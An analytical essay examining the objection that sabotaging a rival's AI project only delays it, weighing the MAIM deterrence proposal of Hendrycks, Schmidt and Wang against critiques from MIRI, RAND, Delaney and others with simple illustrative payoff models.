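# The "sabotage only delays" objection to MAIM deterrence

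## What MAIM threatens and how long it is meant to last

The "sabotage only delays" objection is that a state can set back a rival's AI project by attacking it, but cannot stop a determined rival from repairing the damage and continuing. The threat of delay alone may therefore fail to deter the rival, and carrying it out may pull both sides into a wider war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, as a deterrence regime in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could strike first without inviting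 its own destruction. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds.

MAIM is both a forecast and a piece of advice, a distinction Delaney draws in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The forecast is that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or threaten to, and that the rival will back down. The advice is that states should work to keep this standoff stable, because it is the safest route available. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks on anyone's facilities, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. The objection challenges both the forecast and the advice, because if sabotage does not deter, the forecast is wrong and there is little for states to stabilise.

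### Why a rival's superintelligence would alarm a state

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival close to building it threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival can control what it builds.

If it can, the rival might gain weapons that let it subdue other countries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure all at once. Or it might gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", which would end nuclear deterrence. AI that could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher would do this, and so would a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. The argument does not depend on any single weapon, since a superintelligence would speed up all military research and a state without one would keep falling further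 behind.

This half of the case is more contestable. Delaney points out that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that a few dozen surviving warheads would still be a deterrent. The threat to China also depends on how far it trails the United States, so it would have much less to fear if it stayed close behind. Delaney still estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone reached superintelligence.

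If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, including the rival itself and its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes this as a dilemma in which other countries are worse off whether the builder keeps control or loses it. A promise of good safety engineering will therefore not reassure them. From Washington's side, a more reliable superintelligence in Beijing is also a more usable one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting the paper, uses the same example and then reverses it, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin watching as an American project nears its goal.

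Both dangers are most acute in an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. People still direct much of this research today. In a recursion, thousands of AI systems would do it at machine speed, and a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming one. Human oversight would also be thin, because careful inspection would slow the research and lose the advantage of automating it. Hendrycks has therefore offered the recursion as an example of a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, replies that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to react, and that waiting for one leaves almost no margin for error.

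To argue that a frightened state might attack, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so although the precedents are good evidence that serious people consider a preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, they are rather poor evidence that governments carry one out.

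### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered series of responses, each more severe than the last. The idea dates from the Cold War. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, recounts that "escalation" was at first a tragic notion that any serious fighting between the superpowers, however limited at the start, would soon become total war. In the 1960s strategists recast it as a ladder. War might widen in stages, and a side that dominated one stage could leave its opponent with the frightening decision of whether to move to the next. Freedman adds that the tragic version persisted, because beyond some stage nobody is in control any more.

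The MAIM escalation ladder starts with espionage, which intelligence agencies use to learn what a rival is building, where, and how far along it is. The second step is covert sabotage that makes a model come out of training worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. The third step is overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, and the fourth is physical strikes on the same targets. The highest step is wider hostilities, where a state attacks many datacenters at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", whether it is covert sabotage or a missile strike, and they think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

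They want states to explain the escalation ladder in advance. Each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. Understanding the ladder might also keep states from escalating at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for a version of the regime in which the threat alone leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects.

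### The case against hardening

A state determined to build superintelligence could try to protect its project from sabotage by hardening its datacenters, which means burying them, dispersing them or securing them better. Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening is a losing strategy.

No current defence can protect above-ground datacenters from hypersonic missiles. Building underground takes three to five times as long, which adds several years, and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is also a hard engineering problem, and refitting the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Even a finished bunker would not protect against a disloyal employee or a skilled hacker, and rivals would have years to interfere during construction.

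The paper gives no source or worked estimate for the three-to-five multiple, so it is best read as an informed guess. Apart from the point about insiders and hackers, the argument is mostly that hardening takes time and money. A rich and patient state could accept the delay and expense, and would then own a site that missiles could not easily destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to recognise this, since they also recommend formal understandings against hardening, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which would hardly be needed if hardening were impossible. Their stated reason for the recommendation is that mere rumours of a fortified project could set off a panic.

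*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly friendly to MAIM, also warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting something close to a war.

### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Freedman's chapter discusses NATO's position in Cold War Europe, which illustrates both. Stationing enough tanks and troops in West Germany to stop a Soviet invasion would have been denial. Promising to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons was punishment, because nuclear strikes would have hurt the Soviet Union however well its army was doing.

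Most steps on the MAIM escalation ladder deter by denial, meaning they threaten to make a rival's AI project fail. Covert sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on datacenters all target the project itself, so a state considering a race would expect to spend money on a system that won't work. Espionage does no direct damage but helps the attacker choose targets. An appendix to the paper also fits this reading, since it proposes measuring deterrence by counting the critical, still-unknown software flaws that could cripple a major AI project.

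A threat of wider hostilities, aimed at assets unconnected with AI, would penalize a state for a successful training run without making the run any less likely to succeed. MIRI notes that this rung takes the proposal from denial into punishment. Denial looks weakest against a state with the wealth and foresight to build underground, and for that case Hendrycks and colleagues propose, as a last resort, threatening the state's non-AI assets long before the site opens.

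The objection that sabotage only delays a project is a bigger problem for a threat of denial than for a threat of punishment. Denial is meant to keep a rival from finishing the project, and a delayed project can still be finished. Punishment can deter even if the project is eventually finished, because the harm is meant to outweigh the gain.

### Two standards of success

How long, then, does a maiming attack have to hold a rival back? The April 2025 version of *Superintelligence Strategy* supports two answers.

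Some passages, taken at face value, say that a bid for superintelligence will not succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states seeking an AI monopoly have to reckon with competitors who will maim the project "before it nears completion". A single rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to trigger the attack. The TIME op-ed likewise describes the United States threatening cyberattacks to prevent China from achieving its goal.

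Elsewhere, *Superintelligence Strategy* claims only that MAIM may result in a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". The standoff is "not meant to persist for decades or serve as an indefinite stalemate". While it lasts, states have a reason to open their projects to inspection, because rivals that can see what they are doing have less cause to attack. The paper's conclusion describes how the standoff might end. In a period of economic growth and eased tensions, states would proceed with a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, negotiate how to share the benefits, and develop a superintelligence.

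In the March version of the executive summary, states "preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April version, they "threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The abstract still refers to preventive sabotage, but the revision shifts some of the emphasis from the attack to the threat, which works only if it persuades its target.

These passages set two standards of success. By the first, permanent prevention, MAIM works only if a determined state can never reach superintelligence over its rivals' objections. By the second, useful delay, it works if it delays the race long enough for states to arrange something safer. The texts are consistent if the firm language is about a single state's project and the modest language is about superintelligence as such. On that reading, which is probably what Hendrycks and his co-authors intended, every unilateral bid fails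 and the technology arrives later by agreement. But this still requires sabotage to stop each unilateral bid for as long as the standoff lasts, and the critics doubt that it can.

Readers have held MAIM to different standards, often without saying so. *Against racing to AGI* summarises MAIM as a regime under which nobody builds superintelligent AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage that keeps capabilities low and prevents dangerous systems from being built. MIRI reads the line about completion as a promise of denial and asks whether sabotage can guarantee failure. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise a similar doubt, noting that a state can rebuild datacenters and move its training elsewhere.

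Writing alone, Delaney sets a far lower threshold, counting Chinese attacks as successful if they slow American AI development by at least six months. He still gives the forecast only about a 25% chance, the product of his estimates for Chinese alarm (70%), Chinese action (60%) and American retreat (60%). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) clearly present MAIM as a way to achieve useful delay, writing that they hope it will forestall superintelligence "for some years".

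Whether MAIM succeeds can depend on which standard is used. If a campaign of sabotage delays a state by two years but the state then finishes its superintelligence, MAIM has failed by the first standard. It may still have succeeded by the second, provided that two years were enough to set up inspections and reach an agreement. The paper rules out decades as the aim but doesn't specify how short a delay would be enough, which makes the second standard easier to meet and harder to test.

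Even if sabotage causes a useful delay, the threat of it may not deter. A two-year delay could greatly benefit the rest of the world and still not persuade the delayed state to give up its AI project.

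## The objection: a delayed rival still has reason to race

Three critiques from 2025 explain why a state might keep racing even if it expects a rival to sabotage its project. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubts that an attack can do lasting damage, and so do Wildeford and Delaney. The argument made by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND would hold even if every attack succeeded.

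### What an attack can reach

The delay objection concerns two of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence. The threatening state must be able to carry out its threat, and the harm must outweigh what the target hopes to gain. He thinks MAIM has difficulty meeting either condition.

Sabotaging a training run delays developers but leaves them able to train. Developers track a model's performance closely while it trains, so they would probably notice the damage before the run finished. They could then restart from the last good copy, losing only the work done since. Recovery is harder if the sabotage is subtle enough to pass for ordinary disappointing results, a tactic the MAIM escalation ladder includes, because developers who don't know when the damage began can't tell which saved copy is clean.

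Attacks on hardware have a different weakness, which is that it is hard to hit enough targets. Abecassis says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The chips behind a national AI effort may differ in make, sit in many places and belong to several organisations, so malicious software would have trouble reaching most of them, and operators who noticed it could turn off the power. Missiles and drones have the same problem, and they are also overt, so the attacker has to be willing to face the consequences.

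Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is probably true, but a maiming attack may not need to hit that many. If only a handful of sites can train the most advanced models, destroying them would stop the most dangerous work for a while. How soon it resumed would depend on spare capacity elsewhere.

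Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear retaliation is very likely to devastate its target, whereas the effects of a maiming attack are still theoretical. They note that a state could rebuild its datacenters, move its training, or spread it over many sites, and that its progress on algorithms does not depend on any particular building.

They add that doubts about whether sabotage would work weaken the threat before anyone acts on it. The racing state takes the threat less seriously, and the would-be attacker would accept a grave risk for an uncertain benefit. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if a cyberattack would only slow the Americans down. If Washington expects them to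 think this way, it may treat the threat as a bluff.

Even a believable threat of delay may be too weak to deter a rival. Abecassis argues that a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance, or for its own survival, will not give up just because it might be delayed. He concedes that governments are often cautious. A high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war could deter leaders from a race that looks worthwhile on paper. But fear that a rival will finish first pushes them to race, and where private firms build the AI, a government may see stopping them as riskier than letting them continue.

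### Stopping also costs a state its programme

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state would lose essentially as much by halting AI development as it would in a maiming attack, since it loses the programme either way. A state that fully believes the threat may therefore see little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the comparison in order to answer it.

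Denial usually deters because failing is worse than not trying. A government that orders an invasion and fails loses soldiers and tanks that it would otherwise have kept. Mueller states the general principle in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025): if there is little to lose by making an attempt, there is little reason not to make it, however slim the chance of success. He is writing about attacks on AI projects, but the principle applies just as well to the projects themselves. Racing to superintelligence is expensive, but much of the money goes on chips and datacenters that a state would want for other reasons.

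The RAND argument is therefore separate from the doubts about lasting damage. A better cyberweapon would address some of the concerns Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney raise about coverage, but it would not make stopping more attractive.

However, "essentially the same" is too strong. By stopping voluntarily, a state keeps its hardware and existing models and avoids a confrontation that might escalate. If its rivals object only to an intelligence recursion, it can also keep most of its AI industry. The RAND argument is most persuasive when rivals demand that a state abandon its whole programme but offer it nothing in return.

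### A simple model of the choice

A simple model, purely an illustration with invented numbers, helps to separate these arguments. Suppose that a state races when

p × V × d^T − C > S

Here p is the state's chance of finishing first, V is the value of the prize, and d is a yearly discount for how much less the prize is worth if it comes a year later. T is the delay in years, C is the loss from suffering an attack, and S is the value of abstaining. Zero is the position of a state whose programme has failed. RAND has published a fuller mathematical model of a similar choice, in which states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

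If V is 100 and d is 0.95, a two-year delay reduces the value of the prize to 100 × 0.95², or about 90. If nothing else changes, this loss will change a state's decision only if the state was close to indifferent, with racing worth at most 11% more to it than abstaining.

Suppose that the leading state has a 60% chance of finishing first, that it loses 10 if attacked, and that abstaining is worth 20. If the delay doesn't change the 60% chance, it would have to last more than 13 years before the state preferred to abstain. But a delay of just over three years would be enough for leaders who think the prize loses a fifth of its value each year (d = 0.8), perhaps because they expect to be out of office. This is a weakness in the objection, since critics tend to assume a patient state.

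Delay does much more damage when it changes who wins. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a leader with a six-month lead loses 24 months while its rival keeps the same pace, it ends up 18 months behind. If this cuts the leader's chance of finishing first from 60% to 20%, racing is no longer worthwhile.

| Case | Chance of finishing first | Value of racing | Value of abstaining |
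|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Both states lose two years | 60% | 44 | 20 |
| Only the leader loses two years | 20% | 8 | 20 |

If sabotage sets both states back two years, the leader is still six months ahead and its chance of winning hardly changes. This is a problem for a regime that relies on mutual sabotage, because when each state can delay the other equally, superintelligence arrives later but both have nearly as much reason to race. The threat most strongly deters a state with a narrow lead and little ability to retaliate.

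The leader also cannot count on threats of retaliation in kind to prevent the first attack. A state that is losing the race has a less valuable programme, so it has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. Mueller compares it to a chess player who might happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that if states agree superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may dissuade them from developing it. She still thinks putting chips, datacenters and energy supplies at risk could influence their calculations.

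But the prize may be smaller than the racers think. Delaney argues that a close follower has little to fear. If so, an attack that only shortens a lead could make winning worth less. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let any country safely invade a well-armed nuclear power, so it would be of limited use for coercing one. A smaller prize makes racing easier to deter, but it also gives rivals less reason to risk a war by attacking, so it does not clearly strengthen MAIM.

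The RAND argument concerns S, the value of stopping. Suppose that sabotage always works when a rival orders it, but that the rival might fail to detect the project or decide not to attack. The racing state gets 60 if no attack comes and −10 if one does. If stopping leaves it no better off than failing, S is zero, and the state will race unless it thinks an attack is at least 86% likely. If S is 20, perhaps because the rival has agreed to stop as well, a 57% chance of attack is enough to deter it. Sabotage that always works can therefore deter racing, but how likely an attack must be depends heavily on S.

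### The pull towards punishment

If the threat of delay is too weak, a state could threaten something worse. Abecassis expects MAIM to need the highest step of its escalation ladder before a rival's losses could outweigh what it stands to gain from racing. He considers this shift to punishment far more dangerous than relying on denial, since strategists often regard credible denial as more stable and less likely to escalate.

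In the model, a state that keeps its 60% chance of winning after a two-year delay will keep racing unless the attack inflicts a loss greater than 34, over a third of the prize's value. If the prize is world dominance, a loss that large implies terrible damage, and a threat to inflict it on a nuclear power is hard to believe.

Mueller describes the same credibility problem for a state that threatens retaliation to protect its own AI projects. Nuclear threats can work even when the opponent doubts they would be carried out, because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. Threats of limited punishment have to be more believable. Announcing an exact red line can help, but it also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. In the past decade, American and Russian leaders have also often failed to act on such commitments.

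The need to secure inspections creates a second pressure towards threatening punishment. Abecassis thinks relying on threats of sabotage to secure inspections is circular, because a state needs some view of a project before it can credibly threaten to attack it for crossing a red line. He suggests avoiding this problem by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival agrees to inspections. He knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

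### Incentives to harden, hide and hurry

A state that expects sabotage and means to continue will try to reduce the damage, and it may not need an underground datacenter to do so. Mueller's list of defences includes decoys, duplicate facilities (some in allied countries) and preparations for rapid rebuilding. If an attack would set a project back two years, spare capacity might cut the delay to one, so a state that expects sabotage only to delay it has good reason to invest in recovery. But the state must pay for most of these measures in advance, they can slow its own research, and a partial defence may achieve little because the attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

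Secrecy is another response. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could make it hard for an enemy to judge how far its AI has progressed and where to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is already harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. More secrecy would make a well-aimed attack less likely, but it might also provoke a panicked one, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

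A state facing sabotage also has a reason to hurry. Mazarr argues that if it reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack, which gives the faster state a kind of veto over MAIM. The incentives to race and to strike would then be strongest at the same time. In their 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

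This is hard to reconcile with Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment at which one country gains absolute power. If so, there is no point after which a state becomes safe from attack. The veto argument is best read as a conditional claim that the regime is unstable if superintelligence arrives as suddenly as MAIM's proponents fear, and much less necessary if it arrives gradually.

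Hardening a project against attack also conflicts with racing, because a rival can catch up during the years that fortification takes. A state with a comfortable lead has time to protect its project first, but one that is only months ahead may prefer to risk an attack and move fast. The second case is more worrying, because a successful attack is most likely to change who wins when the lead is narrow.

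### What the critics would do instead

The critics disagree about the remedy. Abecassis wants to keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, with red lines at manufacturing advanced chips or at concentrating the compute that frontier AI requires. Factories and large datacenters are easier to monitor than research progress, and interrupting them would leave a rival much further from superintelligence. He accepts that this would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

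His proposal addresses the weakness of delay better than it addresses the RAND argument. A state that gave up advanced chips or large datacenters would sacrifice far more than one that agreed not to start a recursion, so it would need more in return. He does recommend studying how to combine threats with inducements, including a share of the benefits. Frontier datacenters also already exist, so the threat would have to stop something under way. Strategists call this compellence, and Lonergan distinguishes it from deterrence, which aims to preserve the status quo. Compellence is generally thought to be harder, partly because the target has to back down in public.

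Wildeford and Delaney outline a nearly opposite option, in which the United States refuses to accept MAIM at all. It would harden its projects, conceal their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack. They call this risky, but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination over red lines and escalation, and it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. This strategy would also encourage most of the behaviour that makes the race unstable.

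Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The proposal centers on making AI infrastructure and society as a whole more resilient to threats such as engineered pathogens and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War's lesson backwards, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack rather than on a constant threat to strike first.

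Unlike MAIM's threats, this gives a state more reason to think it can live with its rival's progress. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing. The bigger difficulty is that his plan depends on gradual progress. If a recursion did produce a sudden leap, a promise not to interfere would matter most then and be hardest to keep.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller try to rely less on forecasts of how the race will go. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or slow it. If it worked, a state could survive coming second, so finishing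 first would matter less and a state that fell behind would have less reason to attack. The strategy would do less to reduce the danger that the winner loses control of its AI.

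## The reply: escalating and repeated sabotage can be enough

The critics ask whether a threat of sabotage would make a determined state stop. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the state doesn't stop. Khoja thinks the essay perhaps makes the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper did.

Nuclear deterrence has had to help prevent nuclear war for most of a century, whereas MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that a recursion on multilateral terms would come "much later on". If delay is the sole purpose of sabotage, the objection works only if the delay would be too short or its drawbacks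 too great.

### Pressure on a state that keeps racing

Hendrycks and Khoja assume, for the sake of argument, that a rival is pursuing superintelligence whatever the consequences, and describe what rising pressure could still achieve.

Other states would begin with mild interventions and move to harsher ones, showing their growing alarm and their willingness to go further. If diplomacy has failed to make a red line clear, an early attack can do so. Delaney likewise expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

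But sabotage can signal a state's resolve only if the rival knows who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true of the risk, but developers learn nothing about Beijing's resolve when a model trains badly for no apparent reason. Covert sabotage can delay a rival, but the signalling has to come mostly from attacks that the rival can recognise, and those are more dangerous.

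Pressure can also give a rival a reason to choose less risky methods, if states tie their threats to an intelligence recursion. In the interview, Hendrycks suggests that the great powers could go on competing in robotics, AI chips and drones. This is the best answer to the RAND argument, but it requires rivals to recognise a recursion. Delaney thinks the boundary is fuzzy, and that a state could enlarge its datacenters and training runs so gradually that its rivals never have an obvious moment to act.

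A state that takes the threat of sabotage seriously must also bear the cost of hardening, even if nobody ever attacks. This part of the reply assumes only that the target believes the threat. But both sides bear this burden. *Against racing to AGI* observes that a racer wants to slow its adversary, but mutual deterrence slows the racer too.

Finally, a rival might refuse inspections and talks, continue despite the intermediate attacks, and harden its project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states would then have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps", which they don't specify. But hardening is weak evidence of belligerence, because a government might fortify its datacenters out of fear of thieves or terrorists, or because its rivals have announced that they may attack them. Refusing inspections is better evidence, since a state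 with purely defensive aims could harden its sites and still let inspectors in.

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that, in practice, no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected this response. This is a prediction about how governments would weigh those consequences, and the critics predict the opposite.

### What the proponents have said about striking again

In the objection's scenario, the target is attacked once, then rebuilds and finishes. An obvious reply is that the attacker would strike again. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they describe MAIM as preemption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The word "ongoing" suggests more than one attack. They also write that states disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat, and states could perceive a rebuilt project that way as easily as the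 original.

Neither the essay nor the interview says that a state should attack each time its rival rebuilds, how many attacks that might take, or how long it could continue. The escalation they describe is an increase in severity rather than repetition. A standing policy of repeated sabotage is therefore an inference from their position, though a natural one.

### How the delays add up

A worked example, purely an illustration with invented numbers, shows what such a policy would need. Suppose that each successful attack delays the rival by D years, that each attack succeeds with chance s, and that the rival finishes its superintelligence the first time an attack fails. The chance of at least one success is s, the chance of at least two is s², and so on. The expected number of successes is s + s² + s³ + …, which equals s/(1 − s), so the expected total delay is

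D × s/(1 − s)

With D set at two years, the results are very sensitive to s.

| Chance that each attack succeeds | Expected number of successes | Expected total delay | Chance of at least ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 18 years | 59% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 years | 33% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 years | 17% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | 3% |

Lowering each attempt's chance of success from 90% to 70% removes about three-quarters of the average delay. A few very long campaigns pull the averages up, so a typical campaign causes somewhat less delay than the average. Even at 90%, one campaign in ten fails at the first attempt and causes no delay.

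Repeated sabotage adds to the target's losses as well as its delays, which strengthens the proponents' case. In the earlier model, a single two-year delay did not stop a leading state with a 60% chance of winning. Suppose the same state now expects repeated attacks, and each successful one lowers its payoff by another 10. If each attack has a 70% chance of success, the state still races, because racing is worth about 25 and abstaining is worth 20. At 90%, racing is worth about −58, so the state gives up. It starts to prefer abstaining at roughly 73%. Most of the effect comes from the accumulating losses. If only the first attack lowered its payoff, the state would race even at 90%.

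The assumption that one failure lets the rival finish is pessimistic about sabotage. If the attacker had time for a second, independent attempt in each round, a 70% chance of success per round would rise to 91%, and the expected delay would rise from under 5 years to about 20. A second attempt is valuable if a weapon malfunctioned, but much less so if the attacker never noticed the project or the attacker's leaders became too afraid to act, because it would probably fail for the same reason.

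### Why later attacks may achieve less

In a real campaign, s and D would change as the target repaired the flaw that let the attacker in, spread out its chips and kept spares. If s starts at 90% but falls by ten percentage points each round, the expected delay drops from 18 years to a little over 5. If each successful attack also causes a quarter less delay than the one before, the total is under 4 years.

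Escalation is supposed to compensate, since harsher attacks are harder to defend against. But escalation has a limit, and some states may have trouble carrying out the harsher attacks. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles seemingly can't deliver a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, so China might reasonably hesitate to fire one at a datacenter.

In every round, the attacker must also detect the new project, decide to attack it and succeed. If these steps are independent and each is 90% likely, s is only 73% and the expected delay is about 5.4 years. For s to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 97% likely.

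Detection may be the hardest to keep that high. Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers on MAIM's observability problem gives four reasons. First, chips, compute and datacenters are the easiest to watch, but they are unreliable guides to progress, which may depend just as much on new algorithms, model designs or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which it had built far more cheaply than American frontier models. Second, progress may come in spurts too quick for spies to follow. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, the spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the technology.

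Poor visibility can lead a state to miss a dangerous project or to attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example of the second error, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes the stockpiling for a bid for superintelligence. The calculation above counts only missed projects as failures. Attacking a harmless project could be worse for the campaign as a whole, since it would invite retaliation and use up political support without delaying anything dangerous.

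Arnold is concerned with spotting the original project. Its replacement would probably be harder to spot, because the target would have had a chance to work out what gave the original away. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would improve visibility. The first point fairly defends MAIM against blame for the danger, but it does not raise s. As for inspections, a state that most needs to attack again is unlikely to face a rival that has let inspectors in.

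Political will for repeated attacks could grow or weaken. Delaney points out that cyberattacks are already normal between great powers, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Governments would also have to weigh the risk of retaliation before each new attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. If norms do change, the second attack might be easier to justify than the first, though much would depend on how the target had responded.

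### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's December 2025 estimate of about 25% multiplies his figures for Chinese alarm (70%), Chinese action (60%) and American retreat (60%). The second figure already includes the six-month delay that he counts as success, so his numbers imply a 42% chance that China becomes alarmed and imposes such a delay. The 40% chance that the United States then carries on anyway lowers the total to 25%, and it is a rough measure of how much the delay objection matters. Delaney also mentions that a United States that foresaw all this might never visibly race, which would mean the threat had worked without an attack, but he doesn't estimate that possibility separately.

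He gives reasons for and against expecting attacks to constrain the Americans. The Americans might continue from hardened or dispersed sites, or think that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Hawks could portray any concession as weakness.

On the other side, compute is currently very centralised, and protecting it would take time and money that might let China catch up. China could also tamper with American models, or just claim that it had, so that Washington no longer trusted them for military work. That would make winning less valuable without delaying anything, which the delay objection overlooks. Delaney adds that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and that China might offer to restrain its own programme in return, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

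His 60% for the last step reflects his view that a determined China could do reasonably effective damage without nuclear weapons. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and the total is sensitive to modest changes in them. Raising each by ten percentage points would bring the total to about 39%.

### Whether the time would be usable

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. Wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Sabotage gives them a way to stop violations, and inspections would gradually replace spying as the way to detect them.

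How long a delay is needed depends on what the time is for. Datacenter inspections might be feasible fairly soon. Making superintelligence safe could take far longer, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* estimates that justified confidence in advanced AI would probably take years or decades of focused work. A delay of two or three years might therefore be long enough to set up an agreement but far too short to solve the technical problem.

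An agreement may also become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other would have to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating. In Gan's illustrative example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

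Even the longest of these periods is under three years, which is barely long enough for a plan to hold on for "some years". But in Gan's model, a country responds to cheating by restarting its own development. Being ready to sabotage the cheating country's project might allow a faster response, and Gan finds that faster responses can prolong cooperation. This is one reason to keep the threat of sabotage in reserve after an agreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

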